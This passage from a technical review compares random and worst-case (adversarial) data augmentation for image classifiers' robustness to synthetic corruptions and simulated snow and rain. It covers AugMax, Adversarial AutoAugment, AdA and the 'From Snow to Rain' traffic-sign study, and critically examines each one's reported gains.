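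The other half of DuBIN is instance normalization, which computes the average and standard deviation from each image separately. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018) found in *Two at Once* that it removes differences in appearance, such as colour, contrast and style, but also some information about the content. Their IBN-Net therefore applies it to only half of the feature channels in the earlier parts of the network and keeps batch normalization for the rest. DuBIN follows this design but replaces the remaining batch normalization with AdvProp's separate versions for clean and altered images. These handle the difference between the two groups, while instance normalization handles differences among the altered images, each of which has its own operations and weights.

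Instance normalization improves robustness without any new augmentation. Pan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without it on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested both versions on altered ones:

| Error on ImageNet (%) | ResNet-50 | With instance normalization on half the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 24.3 | 22.5 |
| Brighter photographs | 28.2 | 25.5 |
| Contrast raised by half | 40.0 | 36.0 |
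| Repainted in the style of Monet | 54.5 | 51.6 |

Raising the contrast did not change the error in another version of the network, which applies full instance normalization right after the first layer.

An even layer of haze reduces the contrast of the whole image and adds a constant brightness, and instance normalization cancels both changes. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so the cancellation would be incomplete, but DuBIN could still make a network more accurate in fog without any hard training images. A comparison between AugMax with DuBIN and AugMix with ordinary normalization cannot separate that effect from the effect of AugMax's search for the hardest mixture.

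### The reported gains

According to its abstract, AugMax outperforms earlier methods by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. Tiny ImageNet contains small images from 200 of the ImageNet classes.

The last figure comes from a combination with DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights. Without DeepAugment, the lead on ImageNet-C is only 0.43 points of corruption accuracy. PRIME, which used only random transformations, beat AugMix by 6.7 points on the same benchmark. The two figures come from different networks and training recipes, but the difference is large enough that, on full-size photographs, searching over mixing weights probably matters less than the choice of transformations.

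AugMax's gain on the small images also varies with the network. On WRN40-2, a 40-layer network with twice the usual number of channels, AugMax beat AugMix on CIFAR-10-C by 1.66 points, little more than half the gain given in the abstract.

### Separating the search from the normalization

Wang and colleagues used WRN40-2 for an ablation that also gave DuBIN to AugMix. AugMax with DuBIN beat this stronger version of AugMix by 0.93 points on CIFAR-10-C, so the 1.66 points divide as follows:

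| Change | Gain in corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (points) |
|---|---|
| Add DuBIN to AugMix | 0.73 |
| Replace AugMix with AugMax, keeping DuBIN | 0.93 |
| Both changes | 1.66 |

About 44% of the gain therefore comes from a layer that also works with random augmentation. The remaining 56% is an upper estimate of the search's contribution if each method otherwise kept its own losses, because it then includes the effect of applying half the label loss to the altered image. It also includes any benefit from the extra computation, since each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

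How much of the gain is credited to each change depends on the order in which they are added. If harder images make separate normalization more useful, as the motivation for DuBIN implies, DuBIN would add more to AugMax than to AugMix, and part of the 0.93 points would come from combining the two changes.

The search's gain of 0.93 points on CIFAR-10-C is probably too large to be explained by chance differences between training runs. *IPMix* (2023), a paper on another augmentation method, repeated AugMix training with three random seeds on four networks. The standard deviation of the error was between 0.12 and 0.15 points on CIFAR-10-C and between 0.21 and 0.25 on CIFAR-100-C. If WRN40-2 varies about as much, the difference between two single runs on CIFAR-10-C would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The search's gain is still less than a tenth of the 15.7 points that AugMix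 gained over standard training on the same architecture.

### Searching over the strengths as well

Wang and colleagues also tested two variants that search over the strengths of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation or the size of a shift. Both use worst-of-k with k equal to 5:

- **AdvMix** draws the operations and mixing weights at random, as AugMix does. It then draws five sets of strengths and keeps the set with the highest loss.
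- **AdvMax** chooses the strengths in the same way and then searches for the hardest mixing weights, as AugMax does. It also adds StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly by moving its pixels.

Both variants were less accurate than AugMix on corrupted images, even though their training images were chosen to be harder. This fits the paper's premise that hardness and diversity complement each other, so increasing one at the expense of the other can reduce accuracy.

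Selecting the strengths can reduce diversity. Suppose a rotation's strength is drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum, and stronger rotations always have a higher loss. A single random draw averages 50% of the maximum, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The worst of five draws averages 83%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. AdvMix would then train mostly on large rotations. The effect would be weaker with several operations in each mixture, because the highest loss would not require every strength to be high.

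The type of operation may also matter. ImageNet-C and its smaller related benchmarks contain no large rotations or shifts, so learning to handle extreme ones does little to improve a network's results on these tests. AdvMix could perform better on a benchmark with tilted cameras. AdvMax also adds StAdv, which makes it harder to tell which part of the search hurt performance.

*IPMix* gives another example of training images that became too difficult. A network trained on CIFAR-100 had an average error of 50.0% on corrupted images with standard training and 33.3% with AugMix. The error was 50.1% when the same kind of network was trained with AugMix combined with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. The paper suggests that the combination distorts the images too much, and that the mixed labels may also conflict with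 what the images show.

Searching over mixtures has had some success in another task, locating people's joints in photographs. *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (2021) uses a method that is also named AdvMix but works differently. A second network takes the original image and two randomly altered copies and sets separate mixing weights for every pixel to raise the pose model's loss. For one type of pose model, average precision on synthetically corrupted images rose from 39.9 to 45.4. The baseline is ordinary training, so the gain also includes the effects of the random alterations themselves and of a second loss that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a model trained on clean images.

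### Results on other test sets

The four benchmarks in AugMax's abstract all use synthetic corruptions, and none of the paper's test sets is a collection of real adverse-weather images. The results therefore cannot establish whether the hardest mixture helps in real fog, rain, snow or darkness.

*IPMix* later used ResNet-50 to compare AugMax with random methods, including PixMix, on more kinds of image. PixMix mixes training images with fractals and other abstract pictures. IPMix also uses fractals, applying them to whole images and to small patches, and combines them with ordinary image operations. PixMix and IPMix both choose their mixtures at random.

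| Training method | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 78.6 | 64.0 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 22.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 3.8 |
| AugMax | 22.9 | 67.4 | 62.1 | 3.9 |
| PixMix | 22.4 | 65.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| IPMix | 22.2 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 6.6 |

AugMax's corruption error was 1.1 points lower than AugMix's, but its error was slightly higher on clean photographs and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Its predictions also changed more often between neighbouring frames of short, gradually altered videos. PixMix beat AugMax in every column without any search. IPMix did better still, but its set of operations is described in its paper as separate from ImageNet-C's corruptions even though both include brightness.

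Random methods have also taken the lead on small images. Siedel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that NoisyMix held first place for corruption robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in RobustBench, a public ranking. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with random mixing and noise inside the network.

Of the test sets in the table, ImageNet-A comes closest to real bad weather. It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, and Xie and colleagues mention fog and partly hidden objects among the reasons. AugMax leads AugMix on this set by 0.1 points, or about seven photographs, and the score does not separate the foggy photographs from the rest.

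## Adversarial augmentation policies and searches for the hardest transformation

AugMax searches over mixing weights and picks the operations and their strengths at random. Other methods search over the operations, with conflicting results. A learned search raised accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, an exhaustive search lowered it on CIFAR images, and searches over colour changes helped networks recognize images from unfamiliar datasets.

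### A controller that learns to propose hard operations

AutoAugment finds its policy by training many models on a reduced version of the task. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a single classifier alongside a small controller network that keeps proposing new policies. The controller's reward is the classifier's loss.

A policy here is a list of five pairs of operations. For each image, the program picks one pair at random and applies its two operations in order. There are 16 operations, including rotation, colour inversion, contrast and brightness, and each has ten possible strengths, which gives about $10^{22}$ policies. If $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights and $A_\theta$ for the distribution from which it draws a policy $\tau$, the objective is

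$$\min_w \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim A_\theta}\; \ell(\tau(x), y; w)$$

The maximum is now outside the average over images, so the controller searches for policies that are hard on average across the training set. This is milder than finding the worst case for each image. Suppose rotation produces a loss of 2 on a picture of a bus and 0 on a picture of a truck, and darkening does the opposite. Choosing the worst alteration for each picture gives an average loss of 2, but a policy shared by both pictures gives at most 1.

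Each epoch, or pass through the training data, runs as follows:

1. The controller draws eight policies.
2. The program alters every batch with each of the eight and trains the classifier on all eight versions together.
3. At the end of the epoch, the program compares the average losses under the eight policies and updates the controller.

Operations such as posterizing have no useful gradient, so the program cannot work out directly how the controller should change. It uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that needs only the losses:

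$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{8} \sum_{m=1}^{8} \tilde{L}_m \, \nabla_\theta \log p_m$$

Here $J$ is the expected loss that the controller is trained to increase, $p_m$ is the probability it assigned to policy $m$, and $\tilde{L}_m$ is that policy's loss, normalized across the eight policies. If the normalized losses have a mean of zero, the update makes policies with above-average losses more likely and the others less likely.

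The reported gains on clean test images were large for the time:

| Test error (%) | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | Adversarial AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.87 | 2.68 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 18.80 | 17.09 | 15.49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.69 | 22.37 | 20.60 |

About a third of the ImageNet gain comes from the controller. With only the standard crops and flips, training on eight copies of each image with a smoother learning-rate schedule lowered the error from 23.69% to 22.70%. Random policies lowered it to 21.68%, and the controller's policies to 20.60%. Both used the same number of copies and the same schedule, and the controller adds almost no computation, so the comparison is nearly compute-matched. The controller's advantage of 1.08 points is well above the standard deviation of 0.15 points that Zhang and colleagues report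 over five runs.

The comparison with AutoAugment is less even. AutoAugment's final training run took 160 GPU hours, and its search took another 15,000. The adversarial method, with its eight copies, took 1,280. Random policies with eight copies were already 0.69 points better than AutoAugment.

Zhang and colleagues also saved the sequence of policies from the ResNet-50 run and used it to train other networks. ResNet-200 reached an error of 19.05% with the saved policies and 18.68% with its own controller, compared with 21.52% for standard training. Most of the improvement therefore did not require policies chosen for that network's current errors, although the two networks are similar and probably share many weaknesses. The mix of operations and the gradual rise in their strength during training may have helped. The saved policies worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the error was 2.45% rather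 than 1.90%.

### Replacing the controller with an exhaustive search

In 120 epochs on ImageNet, the controller tries at most 960 policies, so it may never come near the hardest one. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the search succeeds. An average of several losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so an ideal controller would always propose the single hardest policy (unless several tie). Blaas and colleagues found that policy by brute force, measuring the loss on the whole training set after each epoch under every policy in a smaller search space, with 15 operations and five strengths. This is far too slow for ordinary use, but it removes the controller's randomness from the experiment.

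They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs, five times per method. The baseline, which used Cutout, reached 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on CIFAR-100. Training on the hardest policy lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Random policies raised it by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. When the network trained on two altered copies of each image, the gains were 0.8 and 1.8 points. Every figure is the best test accuracy from any epoch, which slightly overstates the accuracy of all the methods.

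More than half of the exhaustive search's choices were rotation, inversion or brightness, and 77% were in the top strengths. The learned controller used those strengths less than 30% of the time and chose among the operations almost uniformly. Adversarial AutoAugment was therefore much closer to random augmentation in practice than its objective implies.

Blaas and colleagues next tried four curricula, which control when the hard policies appear. To save time, they ranked a random sample of 500 policies after each epoch on one batch of 128 images. The table gives the gains over the baseline with two altered copies per image.

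| Policies used in training | CIFAR-10 (points) | CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| The hardest and one of the easier half, throughout | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Easy until epoch 100, then as above | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Easy at first, then gradually harder | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Easy, then hard, then easy again from epoch 150 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

The curriculum that returned to easy policies worked best. Blaas and colleagues tried it because the exhaustive search had overfitted, which suggested that very hard images move the training data away from real photographs. It beat random policies by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and trailed them by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

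They conclude that exact worst-case selection harms accuracy, and conjecture that Adversarial AutoAugment works because its controller is random and introduces a mild curriculum. The conclusion follows from their experiment. The conjecture is weaker because none of their own curricula clearly beat random policies, and they took the controller's results from the original paper without repeating them. It also has to explain why the controller beat random policies by 1.08 points on ImageNet. Training with a random sampler that copied the controller's changing mix of operations and strengths would test the conjecture directly.

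All of these accuracies are for clean images, and the size of the loss probably does not carry over to weather. A network trained mostly on inverted or steeply rotated pictures trains less on ordinary ones, and a clean test measures the resulting loss of accuracy. Harder training images might improve accuracy in fog, provided that they are hard for the same reasons as foggy images.

The narrowing of the training images is more likely to carry over to weather, because an exhaustive search over a fog simulator would tend to choose the densest setting, while real fog is often thin. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) uses learned models of snow and rain to compare random, worst-of-k and adversarial selection.

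### Searching over colour transformations

Two years before the exhaustive test, *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) found a benefit from selecting hard transformations. The allowed transformations change an image's appearance rather than its geometry: contrast, brightness, sharpness, colour saturation, solarizing, conversion to grey, and shifts in the red, green or blue channel. Counting each strength separately, there are 211 choices. A tuple applies several of them in a row, so there are about 9.4 million tuples of three.

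Random search and evolutionary search both look for the tuple of transformations that gives a model its lowest accuracy on a sample of images, applying the same tuple to every image. Random search draws tuples at random and keeps the worst. Evolutionary search starts with ten random tuples, favours those that give low accuracy, recombines them and occasionally replaces one of their transformations. A network with 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell to 16.0% on the worst of 10,000 random tuples. The worst tuple from six evolutionary searches of 1,000 trials each reduced its accuracy to 12.2%.

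Volpi and Murino then compared three ways of training:

- **RDA** (Randomized Data Augmentation) draws a new random tuple from the whole set each time.
- **RSDA** (Random Search Data Augmentation) starts with a list that contains only the unaltered image. At intervals, a random search tries 100 tuples on the current model and adds the worst to the list. Training draws at random from the list.
- **ESDA** (Evolution-based Search Data Augmentation) does the same with an evolutionary search of about the same size.

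The networks trained on MNIST were also tested on other digit collections, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Those trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images, and on STL, another photograph collection. For CamVid, a set of driving scenes, the score is the share of pixels labelled correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | RDA | RSDA | ESDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
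| MNIST, clean | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, worst tuple found by evolution | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| MNIST to USPS (other handwritten digits) | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, worst tuple found by evolution | 56.5 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
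| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 46.6 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| CamVid, clean | 86.2 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| CamVid, worst tuple found by evolution | 31.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.2 |

The large gains on SVHN and MNIST-M are the best evidence here for selection, because the search used neither test set. The SVHN scores of the two search-based arms varied by about 5 points between runs, but their six-run averages were 8 or 9 points above RDA's. RDA was slightly ahead on another test, which shifted hue and saturation at random.

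The CIFAR-10 comparison is flawed because the arms trained for different lengths of time. RDA trained for 200 epochs. The search-based arms added 100 tuples and trained for five epochs after each, which came to 500 epochs before the learning rate began to fall. The longer training may explain some of their lead of 2 or 3 points on STL. On MNIST, all arms had the same number of weight updates, although the searches required extra computation.

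On CamVid, the task closest to driving in bad weather, random augmentation raised accuracy on the worst tuples of transformations from 31.1% to 81.1%, and searching for the hardest ones added only about one point. Volpi and Murino note that some of the altered scenes resemble dawn or sunset, but the CamVid experiments included no tests on real fog, rain or snow.

### Why the two studies disagree

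The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. On clean images, Volpi and Murino's searches gained almost nothing over random augmentation either. The searches did better when the test images looked different from the training images, which Blaas and colleagues did not test.

The search-based arms also keep each tuple they find. After 100 searches, the list has 101 entries, so training uses the newest tuple less than 1% of the time. The rest of the time, it uses the unaltered images and tuples that were hard for earlier versions of the network. The exhaustive method of Blaas and colleagues keeps only the current hardest policy. RSDA is better described as random augmentation from a list of hard cases, and it keeps much of the diversity that exhaustive selection loses.

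Its search is also weaker. The worst of 100 random tuples typically lies around the hardest 1% of the set, so tens of thousands of tuples are still harder. Evolution finds damaging tuples more efficiently, but this stronger search did not help much in training. ESDA and RSDA were within about 1.5 points of each other on every digit collection.

The sets of allowed transformations also differ. Colour changes usually leave a digit or a car recognizable, and they resemble some of the differences between the digit collections. Rotation, which the exhaustive search often chose, does little to prepare a network for upright CIFAR photographs. Volpi and Murino also tested an earlier adversarial method by Volpi and others, which looks for hard images that stay close to the originals in the network's features. It reached only 39.1% on SVHN, slightly below RDA, which confirms that worst-case selection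 needs a suitable set to choose from.

None of this completely isolates the effect of selection, because RSDA also acts as a curriculum. Its list begins with clean images and grows, whereas RDA draws from all 9.4 million tuples from the first step. An experiment could separate the effects of selection and curriculum by growing the list in the same way but adding a random tuple each time instead of the worst of 100.

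### AdA: attacking the weights of an image-processing network

The methods so far choose from a menu of operations. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, introduced AdA (AdversarialAugment), which has no menu. It passes each training image through a second network that normally reproduces, sharpens or repairs images, and makes small changes to that network's weights so that its output becomes harder to classify. One such network is EDSR, which increases image resolution. If $c_\phi$ is this network, with weights $\phi_i$ in layer $i$, the search is

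$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\, y;\, w\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta_i\| \le \nu \,\|\phi_i\| \text{ for every layer } i$$

With $\nu = 0.015$, each layer can change by at most 1.5% of its size. Changes this small can still produce colour shifts, blur and grid-like patterns. AdA starts from a random change and takes ten gradient steps on CIFAR-10, or three on ImageNet. If the result's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original is too low, AdA blends the original back in to guard against images that no longer show the object.

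Calian and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer worst-case augmentation. If the set of allowed transformations includes every corruption that the model will meet, and none of them changes the correct label, the average loss on those corruptions cannot exceed the worst-case loss. The average loss over random draws doesn't provide this limit, because the draws may seldom resemble the corruptions in the test. The argument helps only if training makes the worst-case loss small and the set contains something like fog. By adjusting the weights of two image networks, Calian and colleagues could reproduce most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, but not snow or brightness.

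AdA with EDSR lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.4% to 15.5%. When EDSR's weights were given only the random starting change, with no search, the error was 28.4%. Calian and colleagues conclude that random changes are not enough. However, a small random change to more than a million weights may hardly alter the image, so the two methods may differ in how much they alter images as well as in how they choose the changes. DeepAugment, which makes much larger, hand-designed random changes to EDSR and a similar network, had an error of 11.9%, and AugMix had 12.3%. More search steps did not reliably help, as four steps gave an error of 14.9%, slightly lower than ten steps did.

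Combining methods gave the best results. AugMix and DeepAugment together had an error of 8.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and adding AdA lowered it to 7.8%. The improvement was much larger on ImageNet-C, where AdA used four image networks and reduced the mean corruption error from 70.1 to 62.9. Hardly any of it came from weather:

| Error on ImageNet-C (%) | AugMix and DeepAugment | With AdA added |
|---|---|---|
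| Noise | 50.7 | 48.5 |
| Blur | 61.2 | 58.5 |
| Digital distortions | 59.1 | 44.3 |
| All weather | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Fog | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| Snow | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| Frost | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Brightness | 33.4 | 34.1 |

Pixelation and JPEG compression alone account for about 70% of the fall in average error. The fog error rose, and it also rose on CIFAR-10-C, from 7.2% to 8.7%. AdA can help with weather when it is added to ordinary training. The four-network version lowered the fog error on ImageNet-C from 46.1% to 41.9%. AugMix alone reached 37.9% with far less computation, since each AdA search step needs a forward and a backward pass through both the classifier and the image network.

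The results on unaltered photographs are mixed. On CIFAR-10.1, AdA with EDSR raised accuracy from 82.6% to 86.6%, but adding it to AugMix and DeepAugment lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 87.4%. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, the four-network version scored 61.3%, against 63.0% for standard training, though it improved accuracy on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R from 18.0% to 24.4%. Calian and colleagues note a trade-off between robustness to corruptions and robustness to natural changes in the images, so a better ImageNet-C score from AdA is weak evidence that it improves accuracy in real fog.

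### Adversarial policies in 2026

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) cites RandAugment, which matched AutoAugment without its elaborate search, as evidence that the diversity of the transformations matters more than the sophistication of the search. But RandAugment used a similar list of operations to AutoAugment's, so its result shows only that the compute-intensive search added little. PRIME's gains from new families of transformations are better evidence for diversity.

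Some newer experiments include the necessary control of giving both methods the same augmentations to choose from. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) studies images whose owners have added small perturbations to stop models from learning from them. It compares gradient-guided selection with random sampling from the same set, so a difference between the two cannot be due to the available operations.

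*Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar control to photographs of garlic fields in difficult natural light. The team used a camera on a ground vehicle to collect 561 images with strong sun and shadow, and tested detectors on the brightest and darkest tenths. Their controller resembles the one in Adversarial AutoAugment, but it chooses based on each image how to change the light and texture, what to blot out or distort, and which region to alter. Its reward is the detector's loss minus a penalty for reducing structural similarity to the original.

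| Training | AP at 0.5 overlap |
|---|---|
| No augmentation policy | 90.7 |
| Controller with a random reward | 90.9 |
| Controller rewarded for raising the loss | 91.0 |
| Controller rewarded for raising the loss, with the structural penalty | 91.6 |

Rewarding the controller for hard images added only 0.1 points over a random reward. The structural penalty added another 0.6, which fits the earlier evidence that limits on the search matter at least as much as its strength. There is no comparison with a random policy under the same similarity limit, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from choosing hard images within the limit or from avoiding badly distorted ones.

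The full method took 3.06 hours to train, compared with 0.78 for the baseline, and led by 0.6 points on a second test set with equal numbers of dark, medium and bright images. The controller selected brightness changes for 87.5% of images and pixelation for 89.2%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that it found operations relevant to outdoor light, which is plausible for brightness. Pixelation has no obvious counterpart in sun and shadow, and the controller may have selected it so often simply because it hides small seedlings.

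## Random against worst-case draws from one weather model

A learned weather generator can supply the images for both random and worst-case training, which removes many of the differences that complicated the earlier comparisons. *From Snow to Rain*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, made this comparison on traffic signs. Random draws did as well as worst-case ones in snow. In rain, worst-case training was about four points ahead, but changing the strength of the training weather made a larger difference.

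### Three training methods and two hybrids

The generator $G(x,z)$ adds snow or rain to a clear image $x$. The settings $z$, which earlier formulas called $\delta$, control how the weather looks. Robey and colleagues trained their generators with MUNIT, an image-translation network that does not need paired pictures of the same scene in clear and snowy weather. MUNIT splits an image into a content code for the scene and a style code for its appearance. To make a snowy sign, the generator combines the content code of a clear sign with a style code for snow. That style code is $z$, a list of two to eight numbers in their experiments.

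They proposed three ways to choose $z$ during training:

- **MDA** (Model-based Data Augmentation) draws $z$ at random.
- **MRT** (Model-based Robust Training) uses worst-of-k, keeping the hardest of $k$ random draws.
- **MAT** (Model-based Adversarial Training) climbs the loss for $T$ steps.

Each MAT step is

$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big[\,z + \alpha \nabla_z\, \ell(G(x,z), y; w)\,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves $z$ back to the nearest allowed value if it has left the permitted range. All three methods add the loss on the generated image to the loss on the clear original.

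In the published pseudocode, MRT is a weaker search than it sounds. It draws new settings for a whole batch of images $k$ times and keeps the draw with the highest total loss. If each image's loss is roughly normal across draws, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, choosing the worst of ten draws separately for each image would raise the average loss by about $1.54\sigma$. Choosing the worst of ten draws for a whole batch of 64 would raise it by only about $0.19\sigma$, because high and low losses largely cancel within a batch. *From Snow to Rain* describes the choice as separate for each image, which would make its version of MRT much stronger.

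MAT adjusts $z$ for each image separately, but the pseudocode starts every search at $z = 0$, which may limit how varied the results are. *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres, 2024) introduced two hybrids. MDAT starts MAT's search from a random draw, and MRAT starts it from the worst of $k$ draws.

### How the dataset's snow and rain were made

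*From Snow to Rain* uses CURE-TSR, a dataset of more than two million small pictures of 14 types of traffic sign. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (*CURE-TSR*, 2017) took some of the signs from videos filmed in Belgium and rendered others with a game engine. They then added snow, rain and ten other conditions with Adobe After Effects, a video-effects program. The dataset's official record (Georgia Tech, *CURE-TSR*, 2020) lists these as "controlled synthetic challenging conditions".

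Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) give the recipe in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, a later paper on the parent video collection. They simulated rain with a bluish tint and falling drops, and snow with a white glow and falling flakes, adding more drops or flakes for higher severity. They set the five levels by eye, so that level 1 leaves signs as visible as before and level 5 makes small or distant signs nearly impossible to see. The recipe does not include snow lying on signs or drops on the lens.

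*From Snow to Rain* therefore does not test real weather, although it describes its snow and rain as realistic natural corruptions. Its results can show how selection affects accuracy under these video effects, but not whether either method helps in real snow or rain.

### The experiment

The classifier is small, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the images are 32 × 32 pixels. Every method was trained for 100 epochs with five random seeds. MRT used ten draws and MAT used ten steps. Each method had two versions, one with generated weather at severity 2 and one at severity 5.

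The paper gives 19,610 clean training images and 3,334 test images for each condition and severity. A poster by Temel and colleagues lists the same two numbers for rendered training signs and photographed test signs. If both figures are right, the networks were trained on computer-rendered images and tested on photographs. About 97% accuracy in light snow would be surprising after such a change, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Any mismatch would apply to all the methods, so it should not favour one selection rule.

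### Snow gives a tie, and rain favours MAT

At the highest snow severity, the versions trained with severity-5 weather reached 76.1% with MDA, 76.2% with MRT and 75.8% with MAT. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between MDA and MAT runs from 1.3 points in MAT's favour to 1.9 points in MDA's, which rules out a large benefit from the worst-case search in this setting.

Rain gave a different result. The table shows accuracy at the highest rain severity, where standard training reached 57.9%.

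| Accuracy in the heaviest rain (%) | Training weather at severity 2 | Training weather at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MDA (random) | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| MAT (gradient search) | 70.2 | 62.8 |

MAT led by 4.1 points at one training severity and 3.6 at the other. The similar leads make a real effect more likely. MAT's best version scored 70.2%, against 66.1% for the best version of the other method. A Welch's t-test on this difference gave p = 0.016 and a confidence interval of 1.0 to 7.2 points.

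This result still calls for some caution because it was one of four tests, and a standard correction for four tests would require p below 0.0125. The versions compared were also the ones that scored best on the test images. The five seeds measure only how much training varies from run to run. The CURE-TSR photographs come from 49 videos, of which about 30% went to the test set, so many test pictures probably show the same few signs.

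*From Snow to Rain* recommends MDA as the efficient compromise, with no statistically significant loss at severity 5, but its own rain result contradicts this. The recommendation holds for snow, where MDA avoids MAT's ten search steps with no measurable loss of accuracy.

The paper also gives each method an overall score, which is the average of one divided by its rank across both conditions and all severities. MAT trained at severity 5 came first with 0.506, and none of the top five was a random method. This suggests that the worst-case methods led fairly often, but in this score a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of four.

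### Training severity matters more than selection in rain

Lowering the severity from 5 to 2 raised accuracy in the heaviest rain by 6.9 points for MDA and 7.4 for MAT. Random draws of moderate rain (66.1%) beat a worst-case search over heavy rain (62.8%), so a developer who compared only those two versions would conclude that random augmentation was better.

Surprisingly, milder training rain prepares a network better for the heaviest test rain. One possible reason is that the added drops hide much of the sign. Temel and colleagues observed significant occlusion even at level 1, so a generator that imitates level-5 rain may often make the sign unreadable.

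Snow showed the opposite pattern. In the heaviest snow, MRT and MDAT scored two to three points higher with training at severity 5 than at severity 2. Without test images, a developer would have no obvious way to choose the severity.

### Calibration and the hybrids

The study also measured whether the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins $b$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

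$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A network that is 90% confident in every prediction but right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 20%.

Models given standard training had error above 30% in the heaviest snow and rain. Training with severity-5 generated weather lowered it to about 20% in snow and 20–22% in rain, whichever way the program chose $z$. The best versions of MDA and MAT did not differ significantly (p = 0.59 in snow and 0.34 in rain). Milder training weather gave slightly better calibration in mild conditions. In severity-2 snow, for example, MAT's error was 3.6% after training at severity 2 and 4.1% after training at severity 5.

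The hybrids added computation without a clear gain. After training at severity 5, MRAT reached 60.1% in the heaviest rain, compared with 62.8% for plain MAT. In the 2024 experiment by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, which tested house numbers in bright light, MRAT reached 76.9%, MDAT 78.2% and MAT 80.3%. MRAT scored below MAT in both cases even though its search begins from a point that is already hard, which suggests that harder images are not always better for training.

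### Why AugMix collapsed

AugMix, the random mixing method, scored 29.7% in the heaviest rain, 28 points below standard training, with a calibration error of 54.6%. In snow its score fell to about 55%. *From Snow to Rain* concludes that hand-written random augmentations are insufficient, but the comparison has two problems.

The study replaced AugMix's consistency loss with an ordinary label loss on the mixed images, to match the other methods. This weakens AugMix, but probably not by 28 points, since AugMix without the consistency loss still had less than half the error of standard training on CIFAR-10-C.

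The other problem is that the weather generators were trained on examples of the corruption, while AugMix used no information about rain. MDA's lead over AugMix therefore combines the benefits of a learned generator and of advance information about the test corruption. This lead isn't evidence against random selection, because MDA also selects at random. Neither problem affects the comparison between MDA and MAT, which share the generator and the loss.

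These two problems explain why AugMix might trail MDA, but not why it did so much worse than no augmentation. Its operations may be poorly suited to traffic signs. Temel and colleagues found that flipping training images lowered average accuracy by 6.8%, partly because "no parking" signs, which have one diagonal bar, became confused with "no stopping" signs, which have two. AugMix does not flip images, but overlaying rotated copies could blur such details in a 32-pixel picture. The poor result could also come from an error in the setup.

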